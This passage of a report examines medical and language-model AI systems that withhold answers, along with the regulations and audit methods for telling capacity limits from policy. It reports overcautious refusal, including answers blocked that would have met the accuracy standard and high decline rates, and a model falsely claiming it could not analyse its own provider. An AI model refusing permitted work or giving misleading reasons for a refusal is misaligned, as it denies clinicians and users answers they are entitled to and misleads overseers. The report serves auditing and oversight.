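If as few as six of the 33 people had the disease and nobody followed them up, sensitivity would fall below the trial's 85% target. Referring all 33 would protect sensitivity but lower specificity. If eight of them had the disease, the other 25 would be referred unnecessarily, and specificity would fall from 89.5% to 86.1%.

Leaving out missing results also makes it easy for a developer to improve its reported accuracy. Suppose a stricter quality check had rejected 50 more people, ten whose disease the software missed and 40 without the disease. Sensitivity would rise to 92.0% and coverage would fall to 90.3%, even though the software found no more cases.

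Coverage in a trial can also be a poor guide to coverage in a clinic. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a different retinal program in clinics in Thailand and reported in 2020 that it rejected 21% of 1,838 images over six months, partly because of poor lighting. The program also rejected images with a little blur or a dark area even when it could have made a strong prediction. Those rejections may have been policy-driven withholding, although the label "ungradable" suggests a capacity limit, and only forcing the program to answer on the rejected images could show which it was.

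Some patients never reach the quality check. In its 2018 announcement, the FDA said that doctors should not use IDx-DR for some groups, including people who had previously had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. The trial excluded such patients, so we cannot tell from the 96.1% how many people a clinic would turn away under these rules or how accurate the software would be for them.

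### What STARD and STARD-AI say about indeterminate results

Under STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should explain how they handled missing data and indeterminate results from either the test under study or the reference test. They should also include a diagram showing how many participants entered the study and what happened to them. STARD-AI, an extension published in 2025, keeps this approach and adds items specific to AI, such as details of the datasets and performance across groups of patients.

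A study that follows the checklist should therefore let readers find the 33 missing patients. But a statement such as "we excluded participants with ungradable images" describes how the researchers handled those patients without giving the cut-off for "ungradable" or showing whether the software would have been right about them. The checklist also doesn't require a particular denominator, so a study can report the higher sensitivity as long as it explains the exclusions.

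In a 2013 *BMJ* paper, Bethany Shinkins and colleagues separated invalid results, where something went wrong with the test, from valid but inconclusive ones, where the test worked but the result fell between positive and negative. A blurred photograph belongs in the first group and a borderline score in the second. A clear photograph that a rule blocked fits neither, so a study using this scheme would need a third category for answers withheld because of policy.

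CONSORT-AI, the corresponding checklist for randomized trials, includes an item on how researchers assessed and handled poor-quality or unavailable input data. This item comes closer to identifying why an answer was withheld, but it covers only problems with the input.

### When the EU's duties begin

The European Union's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law also requires an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic software, including software for retinal screening, meets both conditions. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date when duties for these systems begin to 2 August 2028. Duties for emergency patient triage systems, which the Act lists separately, begin on 2 December 2027.

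If a system is on the market before its start date, the Act covers it only after a significant change to its design. It is unclear whether regulators would count a stricter confidence threshold as such a change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change, and these systems may include software that public hospitals use.

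Until then, the EU's existing device regulation is the main binding law for these products. It requires manufacturers to state a device's performance and contraindications, and to monitor the device after sale. It does not specifically require them to report withheld answers.

### What the AI Act's articles require

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after sale and let users monitor the system's operation. A withheld answer could easily be relevant to all three purposes, especially given the extra missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. But the article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so only the general duty applies to medical software. A developer could plausibly comply by logging a time and "no result", without recording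 what triggered the deferral or the confidence score. Nobody has tested that reading for medical devices because the duty hasn't taken effect.

Article 13 requires the instructions that come with a system to state its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how users can collect and interpret the logs. The article doesn't mention coverage, the threshold for withholding or the reason for each withheld answer, though a sensible developer would include coverage.

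Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They would find this hard if the screen showed only "deferred", so Article 14 is probably the best legal argument for reason codes. However, it doesn't specify what the screen must display, and the limitations it refers to could come from the model or from a rule.

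Hospitals also have duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months of logs would cover a sudden rise in withheld answers after a software update, but not cases like the British mammograms, which had a 39-month follow-up.

These duties may become narrower for medical devices before they start. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already offers equal or better protection, so that the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements there. That power covers the articles on logging, instructions and oversight, but not Article 26. The *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, notes that the political agreement left medical technologies under both the AI Act and device law. *Update AI-enabled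 medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would instead make the device rules the primary framework.

One amendment could help developers who build on someone else's language model. A high-risk system's provider and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and either can face fines for failing to do so. A developer could use that agreement to learn the category of any filter that blocks an answer. The European Union did not list filter categories among the required information, so the developer would have to show that it needs them.

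### What applies in the United States

Under American law, software that analyses medical images is a device, so the FDA oversees both retinal screening and chest X-ray programs. When the FDA authorized IDx-DR, it created binding requirements for retinal diagnostic software. Manufacturers must test accuracy under the expected conditions of use, and their labelling must warn about factors that affect image quality and summarize clinical performance for each output. If "insufficient quality" counts as an output, its rate arguably belongs in that summary. The requirements don't include giving a reason for each answer withheld in daily use.

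The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. Software must meet four conditions to be exempt. The first rules out anything that analyses medical images, such as a program that reads retinal photographs. The last requires that a professional be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A program that suggests diagnoses from typed symptoms might qualify.

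The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by stating the intended patients, the required inputs and their quality, and the results and limits of validation. A clinician could learn about an age rule from the description of intended patients. The software should also show relevant unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. These roughly match the reason codes "missing information" and "failed check", but showing them helps little when the input is complete and the model's confidence is low.

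None of those recommendations covers the rate of withheld answers or the threshold for withholding, and none distinguishes withholding for lack of capacity from withholding as a matter of policy. They also concern the basis for recommendations the software presents, and a withheld answer gives the user no recommendation to review. The guidance is nonbinding, and developers may satisfy the law in another way. It still has some practical force because software that fails the legal condition is subject to device regulation.

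The closest American text for AI-enabled devices is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers marketing submissions and how to manage devices over their lifetime. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finalizing it a top priority for the next 12 months. The FDA marked the draft "not for implementation", so it creates no duty to record or disclose withheld answers. Its example model card, a short summary of a model for users, would be a good place to publish coverage next to accuracy.

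Regulation of generative models is at an even earlier stage. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with questions for the public, and the agency says it is neither draft nor final guidance. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper lists guardrails among the features whose changes could alter a device over time. This matters for a medical product built on a model like Fable 5, because the model's provider could change the filter while the product's own code stays the same.

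### What an auditor would still not see

The table shows what each text specifically requires or recommends about withheld answers. General duties, such as disclosing a system's limitations, could also apply to withheld answers if regulators interpret them broadly.

| Text | Force | Rate | Trigger | Threshold | Reason for each case | Capacity separated from policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named | No |
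| US requirements for retinal software | Binding | Arguably, in the performance summary | Image-quality warnings only | Not named | Not named | No |
| FDA recommendations on reviewing decision support | Nonbinding | Not named | Problems with the input only | Not named | Problems with the input only | No |
| STARD 2015 and STARD-AI | Reporting standards | Yes, through the count of participants | Partly, in how researchers handled missing results | Not specifically for withholding | No | No |

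Suppose a retinal program withholds results for three patients. The first photograph is too blurred to read. The second is slightly dark, but the program would have read it correctly if the quality check had been less strict. The third is clear, but a rule excludes the patient because she once had laser treatment. The clinic's log records all three as "no result", and the manufacturer's published coverage comes from a trial that left out patients like the third.

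For each entry, an auditor would need the trigger, the score and the threshold in force that day. The auditor would also need forced answers for groups of similar patients to judge whether the quality check or the laser rule was holding back good answers. None of the texts in the table requires a developer to produce those answers. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and it could ask for coverage and triggers in that template without a new law.

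## What must an audit show to separate a capacity limit from a policy?

An auditor needs four kinds of evidence to tell a capacity limit from a policy:

- a log of the trigger, the component that stopped each answer
- forced answers on a random sample of withheld cases
- a comparison showing whether withholding follows the difficulty of the cases or their topic
- a record of who set each threshold or rule, when and why

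Forced answers are the most important evidence, because separating a capacity limit from a policy depends on whether the withheld answers would have met the acceptance standard. The other three kinds of evidence help explain why the system withheld them. An auditor who relies on only one of the four can be misled.

### The trigger log

A useful log entry lists every check the case failed, the score, the threshold in force and the software version. An auditor can use it to establish what stopped the answer, but not that the answer would have been poor. The threshold may be stricter than the acceptance standard, or the provider may have lowered the score, which a calibration test can detect.

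Without a log, an auditor has only the wording of the response. *Cannot or Should Not?* suggests that wording is a poor guide to the reason for a refusal. Four people independently sorted 501 language-model refusals into categories such as missing information, lack of a skill, privacy and legal compliance. All four agreed on a single category for only 27% of the refusals. For 10.2%, their labels covered four or more categories. Many responses gave no reason, so the annotators had to guess one from the request. The researchers chose unusual refusals, so people would probably agree more often on an ordinary sample.

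Some refusals result from both a policy and a capacity limit. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, a content policy forbids the image and the model can't draw one, so removing the policy would not produce an image.

### Forced answers that do not affect care

Clinicians should not see a forced answer while they are treating the patient. The software can keep withholding it while a copy of the same version computes the answer and stores it in a sealed file, which the auditor opens after doctors have confirmed the diagnosis. The audit then leaves care unchanged, and the forced answer can't influence the diagnosis it is scored against.

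The hospital still has to decide in advance what to do if a sealed answer includes something the clinician missed. For example, a second doctor could check the sealed answers soon after the clinician files the report.

The auditor should sample withheld answers at random, since a vendor could pick easy cases, and should take a separate sample for each trigger. If a program withheld 5,000 answers for low confidence and 250 because of a content filter, a single random sample of 200 would include only about ten from the filter.

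Unconfirmed diagnoses can make the result useless. Suppose an auditor forces a model to answer on 200 chest X-rays, but follow-up confirmed the diagnosis for only 150 of the patients. If eight of those 150 answers are wrong, the error rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 4% to 29%, depending on how many of the other 50 are wrong. Doctors tend to order a CT scan when they are in doubt, so the 50 patients without one may well differ from the rest.

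### A worked audit with a 5% error standard

In a hypothetical hospital, a language model answers staff questions about diagnosis and treatment. The acceptance standard allows 5% error. The model withholds some answers because its confidence is low, and a content filter blocks others. An auditor makes the system release 200 answers from each group.

| Trigger | Forced answers | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
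|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 200 | 60 | 30% | 24–37% |
| Content filter | 200 | 8 | 4% | 2.0–7.7% |

The interval gives the range of plausible true error rates, based on the sample. For the low-confidence group, even the bottom of the interval is far above 5%, so the group shows a capacity limit.

The withholding in the second group seems to reflect a policy, because a filter stopped the answers and their observed error rate is within the standard. But the interval reaches 7.7%, so the audit hasn't yet shown that these answers meet the standard. Pooling the groups would have made all the withholding look like a capacity limit, since 68 of the 400 answers were wrong (17%).

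A larger sample would narrow the interval. The table shows what would happen if the error rate for the filtered questions stayed at 4%.

| Forced answers | Wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 2.0–7.7% |
| 500 | 20 | 2.6–6.1% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.0–5.4% |
| 2,000 | 80 | 3.2–4.95% |

With 2,000 answers, the whole interval is below 5%, though only just. The hospital shouldn't count on that result when it plans the audit, because if the true error rate is 4%, a sample of 2,000 has only slightly better than even odds of producing an interval entirely below the standard. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 500 would be enough about 95% of the time.

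The low-confidence group may also contain two different kinds of case. Suppose the threshold is 0.98, and 80 of the 200 cases scored between 0.95 and 0.98. If three of those 80 answers are wrong and 57 of the other 120 are, the threshold is mostly holding back unreliable answers, but it may be holding back reliable ones in the 0.95 to 0.98 band. The confidence interval for that band's error rate runs from 1.3% to 10.5%, so the auditor would need to draw more cases from it to be sure.

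### The two-pass method for language models

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a forced-answer test for factual questions in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*. In the first pass, the model may answer or decline each question. In the second, it gets only the questions it declined, and the instructions no longer offer the option to decline. Each question then falls into one of four groups, according to whether the model declined it at first and whether its answer was right.

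Pan and colleagues use the four counts to calculate a Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between the chance that a model refuses a question and the chance that it gets the question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that refusals and errors are unrelated.

Each pass gives one response per question, so nobody can observe those chances directly. Pan and colleagues assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to refuse it and one for its tendency to get it wrong, and that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution. They find the correlation ρ between the scores that best fits the four counts, then convert it with the formula

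Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Of 16 models tested on SimpleQA, a set of short general-knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest index, at 0.52, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 0.12. The published figure for Gemma-3-12B lies outside its own confidence interval, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. A high index doesn't make a model reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and was still wrong on 42% of those it answered.

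The index alone can't separate a capacity limit from a policy, because it compares refused questions with answered ones and doesn't account for the acceptance standard. Suppose a model answers 500 questions with 1% error and refuses another 500 on which its forced answers have 4% error. Its refusals track its errors, and the index is about 0.33, close to the 0.34 that Pan and colleagues measured for Qwen3-32B. But if the standard allows up to 5% error, every refusal is due to policy, because the refused questions as a group meet the standard. If the error rate were 40% in both groups, the index would be 0, but the refusals would reflect a capacity limit.

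The index is also designed not to depend on how cautious a model is. When Pan and colleagues used four sets of instructions to make five models more or less likely to refuse, the refusal rate typically varied by 39% of its average and the index by only 9%. That stability is useful for comparing models, but it means a provider could tell a model to refuse far more often without changing the index much.

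An auditor can still use the second pass, and should report its plain error rate next to the index. Pan and colleagues warn that the index may not apply to safety refusals, so it suits the low-confidence group in the worked audit better than the filtered group.

### When a forced answer understates what a model can do

A model may still decline in the second pass, and Pan and colleagues count that as a wrong answer. This rule could change the result of an audit. Suppose the second pass covers 200 cases and produces eight errors and 12 repeat refusals. Counting all 20 as errors gives a rate of 10%, which fails a 5% standard. Leaving out the 12 refusals gives 4.3%, which meets it. The auditor should report both figures, because nobody can tell from the refusals how well the model would have done on those cases.

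Test conditions can also make a forced answer worse than the model is capable of. A model may do badly because the tester gave it the X-ray without the patient's history, or switched off the extra reasoning it normally uses. If its developer trained it to leave certain cases to clinicians, it may have had little training in answering them. Failure under such conditions doesn't show that the system can't do the task, although a good forced answer would show that it can.

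Forcing can also flatter a model if the prompt promises that an answer exists, as it did in the "Unknown"-option experiment.

The auditor should test the system under the hospital's usual conditions, removing only the option to withhold an answer. If the answers fail the standard, a second test with the full record and more reasoning time would show whether the model itself is at fault. If the system passes the second test, the hospital needs to improve the setup rather than the model.

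### Does withholding follow difficulty or topic?

A system that withholds answers because of uncertainty should do so more often as cases get harder, whatever the topic. A rule makes the rate of withheld answers jump at the edge of a topic, even among equally difficult cases. An auditor can look for that jump by comparing cases that are similar except for the feature a rule might use. For a chest X-ray program, the auditor could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds who have the same finding and equally clear images. If the program withholds answers for nearly all of the 17-year-olds but few of the 18-year-olds, an age rule is far more likely than a sudden change in ability at 18.

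An auditor of a language model can estimate how difficult questions are from how accurately other models answer them. Suppose four other models answer 90% of both a cardiology set and a toxicology set correctly. If the audited model withholds 3% of its answers on the first set and 60% on the second, difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference.

This evidence does not rule out a capacity limit, because a topic can be hard for one model and easy for the rest. The same is true of the exam questions that Fable 5 refused and other models answered.

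Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes an 86-turn conversation in which a language model withheld answers depending on the topic. The model readily analysed outside companies and even fictional organizations, but when asked about its own provider, it repeatedly replied that the function was unavailable or that it needed internal documents. It had analysed the other organizations without internal documents, so its claim to need them for its provider is doubtful.

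Lee does not claim to know the cause, but suggests that possibilities include safety measures, concern about legal liability and side effects of training. One conversation analysed by one person is weak evidence about language models in general. The comparison would be more convincing if the auditor wrote the matched questions in advance and asked each one in a fresh conversation.

### Unequal withholding between groups of patients

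A single threshold can make a system withhold more answers for one group of patients than for another, even if the model receives no information about group membership. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied this effect in five datasets, including one of chest X-rays, in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). An auditor who finds such a gap therefore cannot conclude from it alone that the system follows a hidden rule.

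The X-ray model's task was to detect pleural effusion. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with an effusion but no tube, who are the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

In all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models withheld more answers, but accuracy for the group on which each model did worst did not always rise. On the X-rays, accuracy for that group rose at first and then fell. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, it fell steadily. In a language task, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model withheld half of its answers, while accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

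In an invented example, each answer's score is the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 in group A and −0.25 in group B. The system withholds every answer with confidence below 1.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the system answers every case | 84% | 40% |
| Share of answers withheld | 48% | 67% |
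| Accuracy on the answers given | 96% | 32% |
| Error rate of the forced answers | 28% | 56% |

In group B, most of the confident answers are wrong, so withholding the doubtful cases in the middle of the curve lowers accuracy on the answers that remain. The withholding is a capacity limit in both groups, despite the 19-point gap between them, because each group's forced answers fail a 5% standard. The answers the system still gives to group B are the more urgent problem.

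Jones and colleagues reduced the gaps by training models to do as well as possible on whichever group had the worst results. Withholding then raised accuracy for every group, although a small shortfall remained on the X-rays. The method requires developers to know which group each patient in the training data belongs to, and they often don't.

They left open whether groups should also have equal coverage. According to Choe and colleagues, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) later used random abstentions to raise accuracy while meeting a fairness constraint. Equal withholding rates therefore do not rule out a policy, because a developer may have chosen the thresholds to make the rates equal.

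### Who set the threshold or rule?

The record should name whoever set each threshold or rule, and give the date, the reason and the data behind the decision. Suppose a vendor raised its confidence threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 on 1 March. Cases that scored between those values after that date are the ones withheld because of the change, so the auditor can force the model to answer them and measure the change's effect.

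The vendor's reason also matters. Finding a 9% error rate in that band on a new type of scanner would suggest a capacity limit, while a request from its insurer to give fewer answers would suggest a policy. Neither reason is conclusive, because the vendor could have been wrong about the scanner, and the insurer's request could have blocked answers that were poor anyway.

People can also write down a respectable reason after the fact, so a reason recorded on the day of the change, with the test results attached, deserves much more weight than one that first appears when the audit begins.

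A capacity limit sometimes results from a choice made before any threshold was set. If a developer left children out of the training data, the model may answer poorly when forced to answer for children, and withholding those answers would then reflect a capacity limit. But the record would show that the limit came from the developer's choice, which the developer could reverse by collecting more data.

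### From the evidence to a conclusion

The table shows which conclusion each pattern of evidence supports. "Above" and "below" mean that the 95% interval for the forced answers' error rate lies above or below the acceptance standard.

| Trigger | Forced answers | Other evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold or quality check | Entirely above | Withholding rises with difficulty | Capacity limit |
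| Confidence threshold or quality check | Entirely below | The setting is stricter than the standard requires, or the scores are too low | Policy-driven withholding, even if the screen shows "uncertain" |
| Rule or content filter | Entirely below | Withholding follows topic | Policy-driven withholding |
| Rule or content filter | Entirely above | The record may or may not mention poor accuracy | Capacity limit, and lifting the rule would expose clinicians to poor answers |
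| Any | Above for some kinds of case and below for others | Results differ by age, topic or score | Mixed, so report each kind separately |
| Any | Interval includes the standard | Any | Cannot tell yet, so enlarge the sample |
| Any, or none recorded | None, or too few confirmed diagnoses | Only a topic pattern or a stated reason | Cannot tell |

In the worked audit, the low-confidence group belongs in the first row, or in the "mixed" row if more cases confirm that the answers between 0.95 and 0.98 are good. The filtered group belongs in the sixth row until the hospital enlarges the sample. Any conclusion applies only to the software version, settings and patients that the auditor tested.

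### What outsiders cannot establish

Many auditors can only send cases to a system through its API and read the responses. Choe and colleagues show that this access is not enough when a system always withholds answers on some type of case. The system would respond identically whether its hidden answers were excellent or terrible, so no number of queries can distinguish the two.

Users can't see what triggered an abstention or who set the rule unless the API reports it. In one example, a company offers a free image classifier that abstains on some images and a paid version that classifies them all. A user of the free version couldn't tell whether the company withheld an answer to sell subscriptions or because the model's confidence was low.

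Outsiders can still measure withholding rates, compare matched cases and calculate the best and worst results the withheld answers could produce. This evidence may suggest that a policy is very likely the reason for withholding, but it can't show that the withheld answers meet the standard. Outsiders should not try to get blocked answers past a filter. Doing so could defeat a safeguard that exists for good reason, and any answers they obtained would not be a random sample of those withheld.

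Choe and colleagues propose that vendors agree to answer a small random share of the cases where they would otherwise withhold an answer, which they could do without revealing the model. With a 5% share, the vendor would answer about 20 of 400 such cases, and each answer would represent 20 cases. If 14 of the 20 answers are right, the best estimate is that 280 of the 400 (70%) would have been right, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. Collecting 200 forced answers, as in the worked audit, would take about 4,000 such cases.

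In a hospital, the vendor should send the withheld answers to the auditor, not the clinician. If the filter exists to prevent misuse, the provider could instead run the blocked questions itself under an independent evaluator's supervision and publish only the error rate.

Choe and colleagues also developed an estimator that makes fuller use of the data by drawing on patterns in the answered cases. They tested it on 5,000 everyday photographs with two classifiers that shared the same underlying model but followed different rules for abstaining. One answered more often, and the other scored better on the photographs it answered. The estimated difference in underlying performance was between −0.014 and 0.008 on their scoring scale, a range that includes the true difference of zero.

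The method can therefore distinguish a difference in rules from a difference in ability. But each classifier had at least a 20% chance of answering any given photograph, and few vendors are likely to agree to that for cases where they want the software to withhold an answer. A hospital has more leverage than an outside researcher, because it can refuse to buy the software unless the contract requires trigger logs, dated settings and forced answers.
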